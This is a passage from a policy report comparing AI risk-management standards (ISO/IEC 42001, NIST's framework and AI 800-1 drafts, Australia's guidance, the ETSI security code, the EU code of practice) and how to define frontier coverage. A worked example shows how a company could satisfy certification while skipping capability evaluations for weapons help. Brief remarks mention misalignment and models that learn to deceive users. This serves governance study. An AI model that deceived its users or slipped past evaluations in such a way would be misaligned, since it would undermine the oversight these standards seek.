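An explicit mark means only that the text covers a subject, however demanding or undemanding the duty is. For example, NIST's framework advises organisations to stop work in cases such as catastrophic risk until they can manage the risks, which is stronger advice than its reputation suggests. But each organisation decides how much risk it tolerates, and so when the advice applies to it. Similarly, the incident clauses set no deadline and name no authority that must receive a report.

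Most of the clauses in the table are at level 1 on the four-level scale from the testing example, because they state an aim and little else. A few subcategories include parts of higher levels. MEASURE 2.1, for example, requires an organisation to document its test sets, metrics and tools, which is the kind of record-keeping found at level 3. But the framework lacks level 2, a list of the dangers that tests must cover, so a developer could document its tests fully even if they missed the dangers that matter.

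### Certification without a capability evaluation

The most useful check on an "implied" mark is whether a developer could meet the clause and still leave out the item. For example, a company might train a frontier model, sell an office assistant built on it, and want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but never have tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The company first sets the scope, which Clause 4.3 lets it do after considering its circumstances and the expectations of interested parties. It includes the teams that run the office assistant and leaves out the research group that trains and tests new models. The definitions allow this because, when only part of a larger entity is in scope, "organization" refers only to that part. The company has to document the scope, so a customer who reads it could notice that the research group is missing.

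The company next sets its criteria and assesses its risks. It writes objectives about accurate answers, privacy and reliable service. Clause 6.1.2 requires it to identify risks that help or hinder those objectives, so its staff will tend to look for outages and data leaks. Suppose they are conscientious and also list weapons. They rate the consequences as severe but the likelihood as very low, because the assistant is for office work and has a content filter. The clause requires a "realistic" likelihood "where applicable", but doesn't require the estimate to be based on a test of the model.

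The impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 is harder to get past. Helping to make a weapon is surely a foreseeable misuse of a frontier model, and the company has to determine its potential consequences. But it can do so on paper, by describing how bad an attack would be and citing its low estimate of the likelihood. For the control on verification and validation, the company can test the assistant thoroughly on spreadsheets and meeting notes, because in ordinary engineering usage those words mean checking that a product meets its specification and suits its intended use. Finally, management accepts the remaining risk, and the auditors find a complete set of documents.

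No clause rules this out, so the company could hold the certificate. A strict auditor could still object. Clause 6.1.2 requires a process designed to give "consistent, valid and comparable results", and an expert could argue that staff opinion on a model's knowledge of biology is not a valid way to estimate risk. The expert could also ask how the company reached its very low figure when other developers run tests for this purpose. Whether the company passes may depend on which auditor it gets.

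The example shows two gaps. The first is in the method, and a short addition to clause 6.1.2 would close it by requiring developers of frontier models to base the estimate on a capability evaluation. The second is in the scope. Even with that addition, a company could still leave the research group outside the boundary, so an update would also have to bring the training and testing of the underlying model within scope whenever a product depends on it. A drafter who stopped at the table would probably have found only the first gap.

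A standard can direct attention to a particular subject with a single line. Clause 4, for example, says every organisation "shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue". It has no similar line about weapons or attacks on computer networks.

### What ISO and IEC have published since

ISO and IEC have published other documents related to ISO/IEC 42001, including ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to risk management from earlier in 2023. It adapts the general risk standard, ISO 31000, to AI. A second NIST crosswalk shows that it covers leadership, responsibilities, resources, and communication, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, but it goes further on risk criteria. According to Ziosi and colleagues, an organisation that follows it should consider how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to keep measurements consistent, and how several risks might combine. The organisation should also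 collect public information on comparable systems. But they rarely find in the guide the safeguards that frontier developers use, such as filtering for misuse or releasing a model in stages.

Two more documents followed in 2025, both listed in the references of ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on impact assessments, which ISO/IEC 42001 requires but describes only briefly. Another NIST crosswalk lists clause titles from the draft of ISO/IEC 42005, including allocating responsibilities, approval, recording and reporting, and monitoring and review. In the example above, a company that followed such guidance would produce a better-organised assessment, but the assessment could still rest on a guess about what the model can do. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It may make auditors more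 competent and consistent, but they would still audit against ISO/IEC 42001, which does not require capability evaluation.

SC 42 has also been adding generative AI to its older standards on terms and concepts, and working on a separate series about testing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119. The testing series is more likely than these additions to help with frontier models, because a requirement can refer to a test method. A company can hold a certificate without using the series until ISO/IEC 42001 or a regulator requires it.

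In July 2026 the British Standards Institution still listed the December 2023 edition of the management-system standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2023), as current, so no revision aimed at frontier systems had replaced it. Countries and regions that adopt the standard receive the same text. Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2024) records that Australia adopted it unaltered in February 2024. The European edition, which Slovenia's standards body published in May 2026 as SIST's *Information technology* (2026), has a new date but contains the 2023 requirements. The date of a national edition can therefore be more than two years later than the date of its content.

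NIST is revising its framework, but the known reason has little to do with frontier systems. According to a notice on the online version of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The revision was still in progress in June 2026, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Those deletions alone would not change any mark in the table. NIST had planned to formally review the framework by 2028, and ISO/IEC 42001 would be due for review by the end of that year under the usual five-year cycle.

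### Comparisons with developers' own safety frameworks

A gap check can also start from frontier developers' own policies and work back to the general standards. In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues, a group of 23 researchers led from the University of Oxford, examined the safety frameworks, or capability scaling policies, of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. They compared these with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, a guide on writing safety into standards (ISO/IEC Guide 51) and the standard on risk management for medical devices (ISO 14971). They left out ISO/IEC 42001 because managing risk is only one part of a management system. The comparison followed the usual stages of risk work, from assigning responsibility and setting criteria to identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks.

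The company frameworks went further than the general standards on frontier models. They listed the dangers in advance, mostly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Microsoft looked for early signs of a dangerous ability and ran deeper tests only if it found them, an efficient approach that Guide 51 lacks. Google tested its models with added software tools so that the results would reflect what users might build. Some frameworks had channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly cover. ISO/IEC 42001 partly fills this gap with a control on communicating incidents, so a drafter who checked only the risk standards would overstate the gap.

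The older standards covered the reasoning behind a decision better than the companies' frameworks did. They define risk, though not all in the same way. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and ISO 14971 as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The companies mostly did not state their definition. They also set thresholds without explaining why they chose those levels, and Ziosi and colleagues could seldom tell how a test score translated into the likelihood or severity of real harm. Where a framework had several tiers, it was unclear whether the same tier meant the same amount of risk for cyberattacks as for biological weapons.

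Aircraft designers work to a limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which a single aircraft would take about 114,000 years of nonstop flying to reach. Frontier AI developers usually set their thresholds by describing a scenario in words, such as a model giving serious help to someone who wants to build a weapon. It would be unfair to demand a number like aviation's from them now, because aviation engineers have decades of data on how parts fail and a developer has no comparable record for a model released last month. But a developer could at least explain why it chose its threshold and how sure it is that its tests would detect a model crossing it.

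Some existing safety rules would transfer to frontier AI almost unchanged. Under ISO 14971, a medical device maker may rely on the risk analysis of a similar device, but it must first systematically evaluate how the differences could affect the hazards. Frontier developers also reuse results from similar models. Meta uses comparable models to decide which tests to run, and Anthropic tests more fully when a new model is notably more capable than earlier ones. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether any company examined the differences as carefully as a device maker must. A frontier standard could require this examination in one sentence. It could also adopt Guide 51's practice of judging risk both before and after applying safeguards, as Microsoft already does.

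The study has limits as a guide for drafters. It compares documents, and a company's private reasoning may be more or less careful than its published policy suggests. It covers five long-established frameworks as they stood in 2025, and companies can revise theirs at any time. Several of the researchers also work for organisations that write or promote standards, which may make them more hopeful about standards than outsiders are. Still, anyone can check their main observations against the published texts. Other researchers had already drawn on both traditions to propose ways to manage frontier risk, but according to Ziosi and colleagues, these proposals often left the relation between the two implicit.

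### Whether the existing standards are enough

Some people in business doubt that frontier AI needs a new set of standards. The International Chamber of Commerce points out in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that standards bodies regularly decide whether to revise, confirm or withdraw each document, which it regards as an advantage over other instruments. The trade publication PYMNTS, in *Oxford Study Says AI Safety Should Build on Existing Global Standards*, similarly describes the Oxford comparison as a challenge to the idea that AI requires an entirely new regulatory architecture.

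There is a good argument for this view. Clause 6.1.4 already covers foreseeable misuse, and NIST designed its framework to address new risks as they emerge. A competent developer that took either text seriously would run capability evaluations without being told to. On this view, the company in the example has applied the standard badly, and the remedy is better auditors. A new text would take years of committee work, and companies might have to satisfy two overlapping sets of requirements.

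But "properly applied" assumes agreement on what proper application is, and that agreement is still missing for frontier risks. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) finds significant ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it and who should do it. NIST warned in 2023 that experts had not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risks. It also conceded that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people cannot settle how much risk to tolerate, which describes frontier AI fairly well. Better auditors would help, but without more specific standards each would have to invent a threshold. The surgeon comparison also fails in one respect, because hospitals do set specific rules, such as those on hand washing.

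Regular review may not keep the standards up to date. A review can end with the committee confirming the existing text, and a frontier developer can release several generations of models before the first review of ISO/IEC 42001 is due. The Oxford study doesn't support leaving the texts alone either, since Ziosi and colleagues want future standards for frontier AI to combine the older standards' vocabulary and sequence of steps with the thresholds, tests and safeguards of the company frameworks.

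Diver's experiment with hypothetical cases could test the claim that the existing standards are enough. A standards body could give a dozen auditors the example company's file and ask whether they would certify the company. If nearly all refused and cited the same clauses, the case for new requirements would be much weaker, and a note on interpretation might be enough. If the auditors disagreed, the standards body would have to put the missing content in a text that every auditor uses.

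## Choosing the form of the update

Once drafters know what a general standard leaves out, they have to decide where to put the missing content. NIST kept its framework unchanged and published more detailed documents alongside it. Australia replaced its standard with a new one. Britain took a national code to a European technical standards body, and the European Union had independent experts write a code under a statute. The form largely determines how soon the guidance can appear and how much legal weight it carries. The American and Australian updates both became vaguer on points that matter for frontier systems, so the form alone doesn't guarantee more specific guidance.

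### Additions to the NIST framework

NIST spent about 18 months on the original framework, with contributions from more than 240 organisations. The process included a request for information in July 2021, a concept paper that December, and two drafts in 2022, each with a workshop (NIST, 2021). Reopening an agreement among so many contributors to cover chatbots would probably have taken just as long. NIST instead wrote a companion document, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), and published it on 26 July 2024, about nine months after the executive order that requested it.

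The profile applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. According to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the profile offers more than 200 actions across twelve categories of risk. The categories include information about chemical and biological weapons, invented facts, privacy and intellectual property. Each action carries the number of the framework subcategory it supports, so a company that already uses the framework can see where the new advice belongs.

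In one action, NIST advises frontier developers to prepare a test plan before they develop highly capable models, and to check periodically for abilities related to weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. This advice is at level 2 of the four-level scale from the testing example, and the framework itself has nothing at that level. But most of the profile is about ordinary uses of generative AI. NIST also expects organisations to choose the actions that suit their own goals and priorities, so a developer could adopt 150 of the 200 actions and leave this one out.

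On the same day, NIST released a draft of a narrower document, NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). NIST took comments on the draft until 9 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that is very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that threaten public safety. The draft covers only deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's network, and is mainly for the companies that first build such models.

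The document has seven objectives: anticipate misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, manage it before release, respond to misuse afterwards, and be open about all of this. Under each objective, the institute lists practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and records that would show whether a developer had done so. These records make compliance easier to check than it is under the framework. A developer may use a different practice, but the institute then suggests a similar level of documentation and an explanation of why the alternative works at least as well. This partly addresses the problem of "equivalent" methods because it specifies the evidence, although nobody outside the company has to judge it.

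### The two drafts of AI 800-1

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 15 January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute revised it in response to feedback from more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society. The second draft kept the seven objectives under slightly different names, added a great deal of material, and changed what developers should decide in advance.

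| Point | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (practice 2.1) | Identify the level of misuse risk that the organisation considers unacceptable, with a threshold for each threat. | Match the abilities expected of the model to the safeguards that would manage the risks. |
| Record of the planning | The thresholds. | The procedure and criteria for choosing safeguards, and an argument that they are adequate. |
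| Release (practice 5.3) | Release the model only if the risk is under adequate control. Otherwise, consider modifying, delaying or cancelling the release. | If the risk can't be brought under adequate control, decide whether to modify or delay the release. |
| Margin of safety | A gap between the estimated risk and the risk the organisation tolerates. | A gap between the estimated risk and the risk it anticipates in the real world. |
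| Testers who attack the safeguards | Rely on outside experts who are meaningfully independent of the developer. | Consider independence as one factor among several, such as expertise. |
| Reports of problems (practice 6.3) | Protect and reward people who report problems, and settle the concerns of staff and contractors promptly. | Do the same, and deal with concerns from the public too. |
| Appendices | A glossary and a list of safeguards. | The same two, plus one on measurement, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. |

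The change to practice 2.1 matters most. Suppose a developer expects its next model to help untrained people with laboratory work that could lead to a biological weapon. Under the first draft, the developer would write down its risk threshold before building the model. It might call the risk unacceptable if novices who use the model complete a harmless stand-in task more than twice as often as novices who don't (the figures here are invented). If novices using the model then completed the task 2.5 times as often with all safeguards on, anyone with the records could see that the model had exceeded the developer's threshold.

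Under the second draft, the same developer would list its planned safeguards, such as a filter, training to refuse harmful requests, and restricted access, and explain why they should be enough. After the same test result, it might add a safeguard or rewrite the explanation. An assessor could call the explanation weak but couldn't point to a limit the developer had broken.

The first draft was less strict than this comparison makes it look. The company chose its own thresholds, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised it to weigh benefits against risks and to adjust the thresholds if, for instance, the expected benefits grew. A company under commercial pressure could have used that advice to loosen its thresholds after seeing its results, though it would at least have had to change a document that others might have read.

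The U.S. AI Safety Institute kept some firm instructions in the second draft. Both drafts recommend that a developer adjust or halt further work on a model when the risk of theft is too high. The second draft's list of safeguards also includes a heading about stopping development of a model that presents significant misuse risk, but the advice under it is milder and recommends changing the development plan and, if necessary, delaying.

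The second draft is clearly more specific about methods than the first. Its new appendix on measurement sorts tests by setting, from written questions to physical laboratory work, and by how closely they resemble the misuse they are meant to predict. A close match might be a tester trying to break into a real computer system with the owner's permission. For biological weapons, the closest safe test might be to see whether a model helps someone make a harmless agent with similar properties. According to the appendix, if a model fails at a task much easier than the real misuse, that is some evidence that it can't do the real thing, but success at the easy task is much weaker evidence that it can.

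The appendix on chemical and biological misuse gives developers a starting list of attackers: an organised violent group with some funding, a person with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers can then ask which obstacles a model would remove for each attacker. So between the two drafts, the guidance on how to test moved up the four-level scale, while the guidance on what to do with the results moved down.

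### Comments on AI 800-1

Industry and safety researchers wanted different changes to the draft. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) asked the institute to acknowledge that nobody can yet measure misuse risk well, and to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. The second draft partly meets this request. In a new footnote, the institute concedes that some objectives may not be fully achievable given the state of the science, in which case the practices mainly help developers make progress. The AI Alliance, whose members include companies and universities that favour open models, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

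The most detailed public response came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in Oxford. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, welcomed the draft but disputed how it used thresholds. The institute had not defined "risk threshold" and seemed to use it interchangeably with "risk tolerance". GovAI suggested reserving "risk threshold" for limits on the probability and severity of harm, as distinct from a capability threshold, which concerns what a model can do and which safeguards would then be adequate.

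They argue for using both risk and capability thresholds. A risk threshold is more principled because society ultimately cares about harm. But nobody can yet estimate reliably how likely a given model is to contribute to an attack, so a release decision that depends on such an estimate is unreliable too. Testers can measure a model's abilities more reliably. A developer should therefore use its risk threshold to set the capability threshold, and compare test results with that. It should release the model only if the model lacks the dangerous ability or adequate safeguards are in place.

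The institute followed half of this advice in its second draft. It removed the risk thresholds from practice 2.1 and told developers to connect abilities with safeguards, which resembles GovAI's definition of a capability threshold. But it didn't recommend setting a level of ability in advance or making release depend on it. A developer following the January draft therefore has neither a risk threshold nor a capability threshold unless it decides to set one.

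Schuett and colleagues made several other requests, and the institute was more receptive to the smaller ones. They wanted the guidance to mention physical security and to fit with the safety commitments that leading companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The second draft includes physical security in its planning advice and suggests that companies align their public reports with the Seoul commitments. GovAI also wanted a clearer definition of the models in scope, a safety case before the release of the most capable ones, monitoring suited to AI agents, and reports on near-misses. The institute kept the broad definition from the executive order and added no practices for the other three requests.

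Other commenters addressed the draft's scope and the order of its objectives. In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accepted the focus on misuse but pointed out that accidents and misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) would need guidance later. The second draft still excludes accidental harm. In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation warned that misuse could cascade through networks of interacting agents. In *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, IAPS proposed reordering the objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from before training to after an incident. The US AI Safety Institute kept its order and added a diagram that places the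 objectives along that cycle.

A second round of comments closed on 15 March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology submitted its comments, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the day before. No final version of the NIST guide seems to have followed. In a March 2026 note added to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, Werner (2024) still called the guide an active initiative, but gave that status as of August 2025.

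The change of administration is a likely reason NIST hasn't finalized the guidance. Both drafts rest on an executive order that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft appeared, and the institute that wrote them soon had a new name and different priorities. NIST itself hasn't given this explanation. The most detailed American guidance on misuse of frontier models remains a draft, which developers can cite or ignore and auditors can't treat as the agency's settled advice.

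### Later NIST documents and the revision of the framework

NIST has continued to add documents. The table lists the framework and the main additions but omits AI 800-2 and AI 800-3, two reports on how to test language models.

| Date | Document | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Final, now under revision |
| July 2024 | Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Final |
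| July 2024 | Guidelines on misuse (AI 800-1) | First draft |
| January 2025 | Guidelines on misuse (AI 800-1) | Second draft |
| December 2025 | Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft |
| April 2026 | Profile for critical infrastructure | Concept note |
| July 2026 | Templates for public documents about AI systems | "Zero draft" |
| August 2026 | Method for designing AI evaluations (AI 200-2) | First public draft |
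| October 2026 | Practices for incidents with AI agents | Published |

Only three of the nine entries were final when NIST issued them. Many of the additions are also general. NIST describes the Cyber AI Profile as covering the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and attacks that use AI, for any organisation with a network to protect. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes AI 200-2 as a four-stage method by which organisations build their own evaluations, because NIST did not want to rely on one-size-fits-all tests. This method suits a hospital or a bank, but it doesn't specify which dangerous abilities a frontier developer should look for.

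The zero draft is meant to combine NIST's speed with the standing of a formal standard. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), in this pilot scheme NIST collects views on a topic, works them into a thorough preliminary text, and plans to submit the result to a standards organisation after further comments. The organisation's committee would then start with a nearly complete document, but it would still have to hold its own votes and could change any part of the text.

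NIST also plans to adapt its main guide on responding to computer security incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It is considering one part for security incidents that involve AI systems and another for harm from misuse, malfunction or other unintended actions.

In late August 2026, NIST was still describing the revised framework as in progress. Some commercial websites have reported that NIST published a draft of version 2.0 in April, but NIST's own pages contradict them. The reports may have confused the draft with a concept note that NIST released on 7 April for a profile that would apply the existing framework to operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water services. Anyone who cites "AI RMF 2.0" as a published text should be asked for a link to it.

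The great advantage of adding documents is that nobody who relies on the old text has to change anything. But this also means a company can truthfully say it follows the NIST framework without having opened the profile or either draft on misuse. A customer who wants the frontier content has to name the specific document, and sometimes the specific draft.

### The replacement of Australia's standard

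Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard on 5 September 2024. Its ten guardrails covered accountability, risk management, data, testing, human control, telling users about AI, ways for people to challenge decisions, openness between suppliers, record-keeping, and consulting those affected. The department wrote this first version mainly for organisations that deploy AI systems built by others. It planned to give developers more guidance in the next version, and in early 2025 it consulted on a draft that included this guidance.

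On 21 October 2025 the National AI Centre, part of the department, replaced the standard with the Guidance for AI Adoption. The guidance reduced the ten guardrails to six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan for them, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. It has two parts, a short one for organisations new to AI and a longer one for governance staff and technical experts.

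The longer part gives technical readers more detail, which developers can use. But the duty that matters most for frontier systems barely changed. The old fourth guardrail was to test models and systems and monitor them after deployment, and the new fifth practice is to test and monitor. Neither version includes a list of the dangerous abilities that a frontier developer should test for, or a call for a threshold that would delay a release. A company with a model that could help someone attack a power grid would find only general advice to test it.

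The new title is a good indication of why. The government wanted more businesses to use AI, and guidance on adoption has to make sense to a small firm that has just bought a chatbot. Most Australian organisations are in that position, and no Australian company trains frontier models. Plans for legislation were also fading. In September 2024 the government had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI that were nearly identical to the voluntary ones, so companies could use the voluntary standard to prepare for a law. By August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, was recommending that the government pause that proposal until officials had checked existing law for gaps.

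The simpler text has a reasonable defence. A small firm may read six practices and act on them, whereas it would have ignored ten guardrails with many sub-clauses. Frontier developers are based outside Australia and already face requests from American and European authorities, so a separate Australian list of capability tests might only have added paperwork.

This is a better reason for having a short guide for ordinary businesses than for having no text for developers. A business guide and a developer text could have coexisted, as they do in the NIST collection. Australians use frontier models regardless of where the developers are based, and a government department buying one could have used a developer section as a list of questions for the seller. Because the update replaced the earlier document, a single text had to serve everyone, and it was written mainly for the largest group of readers.

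Later Australian documents have not filled the gap. In the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws and dropped the separate mandatory guardrails. It also published advice for businesses on labelling AI-generated content. The AI Safety Institute is more relevant to frontier systems. The government announced it in November 2025 with 29.9 million Australian dollars in funding and planned to open it in early 2026. Such an institute can test advanced models and might eventually write the developer guidance that the update left out.

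### From a British code to an ETSI standard

Britain began with a narrower subject, the security of AI systems themselves. On 31 January 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which has 13 principles covering a system from design to disposal. The code deals with attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning the training data or stealing the model, but not with crimes a model might help someone commit against others. The department intended from the start to use the code as the basis for an international standard, and it submitted the text to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute.

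The department had done this before with its 2018 code on the security of consumer devices such as internet-connected cameras. ETSI turned the voluntary code into a technical specification in 2019 and a European standard in 2020. Britain later made three of the code's main requirements law, including a ban on universal default passwords, and these became binding within about six years of the code's publication. By then, manufacturers in many countries were working to the ETSI version.

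The AI code moved faster. ETSI published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, less than three months after the original. A European standard, EN 304 223, followed around the end of the year, after national standards bodies voted on it. National standards bodies in Europe must adopt a European standard as their own and withdraw conflicting ones, so the code has a wider reach than any British department could have given it.

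Principle 6 shows how the text works. Its title is only "Secure your infrastructure", which would be level 1 on the four-level scale. Beneath the title are separate provisions, each addressed to particular people. The word "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. In outline:

- Developers and operators shall review who has access to their models, data and training systems, and choose appropriate measures to secure them.
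- Developers who let outsiders use a model through a programming interface shall apply controls against attacks by that route, such as a limit on how fast anyone can send requests.
- Developers shall keep separate environments for developing and tuning models, with technical controls on access.
- Developers and operators shall publish a policy on how people can report security flaws.
- They shall write, test and maintain plans for handling incidents and restoring the system.
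- Where they use a cloud company, they should make sure that the contract supports all of this.

An assessor can check several of these provisions with little dispute, such as whether a company has published a policy on reporting flaws and when it last tested its recovery plan. The first two provisions are harder to check because the word "appropriate" appears again, and because even a rate limit of a million requests a second would comply. Most of the principle therefore falls between levels 2 and 3.

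Turning the code into a standard did little to change this. The detail was already in the British text, and ETSI mainly added formal wording, a wider group of reviewers and a recognised status. A separate ETSI guide gives examples of how to meet each provision, but a company can comply without following them. The requirements are also a baseline for all AI systems. A frontier developer whose weights would interest a foreign intelligence service has the same duty to secure its infrastructure as a firm with a customer service bot, and has to work out for itself how much stronger its defences should be.

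### The European Union's code under the AI Act

The European Union started from binding law. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places four main extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as models "with systemic risk". Providers must evaluate their models, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. The article on these duties is less than a page long. The legislators knew companies would need more detail, so in Article 56 they told the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice.

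The AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs and began work on the code in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including model providers, smaller companies, academics, civil society groups and rights holders. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the finished code, but it was published on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

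The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the few whose models count as carrying systemic risk. Because this stricter chapter does not have to make sense to small businesses, the code solves a problem that the Australian update could not solve.

The safety and security chapter consists of ten commitments, each divided into measures. A provider first writes a framework for managing systemic risk. It then identifies the risks of a particular model, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. Two more commitments cover safeguards and security. The remaining four cover reports on each model to the AI Office, responsibility within the company, serious incidents, and records.

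The measures are often specific about what providers must do and when. For example, a provider has to review its framework at least once a year and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. An official can easily check whether a provider has met both deadlines. The experts left more room on scientific questions, letting providers define their own levels of acceptable risk within limits that the chapter sets. The measures are close to level 3, and they apply to the companies that general standards don't single out.

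Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must still meet the duties in the Act that it covers. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories can point to the code when the AI Office asks how they meet the Act, while companies that refuse to sign have to show compliance by other means and can expect more questions. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the early signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

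Meta refused the ten commitments, which were voluntary, but the four duties still applied to it. From 2 August 2026, the Act allows the Commission to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. There is no comparable penalty for ignoring AI 800-1.

Under the Act, a provider that meets a harmonised standard (a European standard that the Commission has requested and formally referenced) is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Following the code does not create this presumption and is not conclusive proof of compliance. The code was meant to serve until harmonised standards exist, which may take years because standards committees work slowly.

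### Matching the form to the publisher's powers

A body's legal powers and influence limit the forms it can choose. NIST can't attach a code to a statute because Congress hasn't passed one, and a small country may have little influence over an ETSI committee. A national body without legal powers should probably leave the general standard in place, publish a separate text for frontier developers, and offer that text to a standards organisation once it has had some use. NIST's zero drafts follow this order, though the first covers documentation rather than dangerous capabilities. A body without legal powers should also commit to a date for the final version, to avoid a delay like that of AI 800-1, which has been a draft for more than two years.

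The European form is the strongest where a statute exists. It is slower than it looks, because the ten months of drafting followed more than three years of work on the Act. Replacing the old text makes most sense when it is wrong or its readers are all of one kind, and neither was true in Australia.

| Form and case | Speed | Authority | Detail for frontier developers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
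| Adding documents (NIST) | About nine months for AI 600-1; AI 800-1 unfinished after more than two years | Voluntary, with the agency's reputation behind it | High on methods of testing, low on limits | Companies can follow the general text and ignore the additions |
| Replacing the text (Australia) | 13 months from the first text to the second | Voluntary | Low | One text for all readers favours the largest group |
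| Turning a national code into a technical standard (Britain and ETSI) | Under three months to a specification, about a year to a European standard | Voluntary, but contracts and laws can refer to it | Medium, and only on security | The same baseline applies to every AI system |
| Writing a code under a statute (EU) | About ten months, after more than three years for the statute | Voluntary to sign, with binding duties and fines behind it | High on acts, records and deadlines | It needs a statute first, and companies can decline to sign |

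## Defining the systems covered and the risk thresholds

Drafters of any update must define its coverage and set a risk threshold. The coverage definition separates frontier systems, or their developers, from all others. The risk threshold applies only to those covered and marks the point at which they need stronger safeguards. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework separates frontier systems or developers from others, and both let each organisation choose its own risk threshold. Legislators in Europe and three American states have had to define coverage in binding law, so drafters can start from their wording.

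### Four tests of coverage

A standard can decide which systems it covers based on the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, the size of the company behind it, or what people use it for. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, and lists what makes such a test practical. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, the department must consider how simple the test is, whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

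Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, does well on all these points. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that developers can estimate it before training and measure it fairly easily afterwards. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. A fixed compute threshold may therefore miss an efficient but dangerous model.

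Defining covered systems by their capabilities targets the danger more directly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered models that could substantially help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, even if safeguards kept ordinary users from accessing that ability. But nobody can be sure what a model can do until it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a developer whose duties begin when it discovers a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one.

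A size test uses a company's revenue or spending, which its accounts already record. It exempts start-ups, even those that build dangerous systems. California's legislators concede in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

A use test attaches duties to applications such as hiring or lending. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required businesses that use AI, as well as its developers, to produce risk plans and impact assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that merely advertising a job on social media might have triggered these duties, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Use tests suit a bank's loan software better than a frontier model. If a model learns in training to deceive people, its users can't easily detect this and may be deceived themselves.

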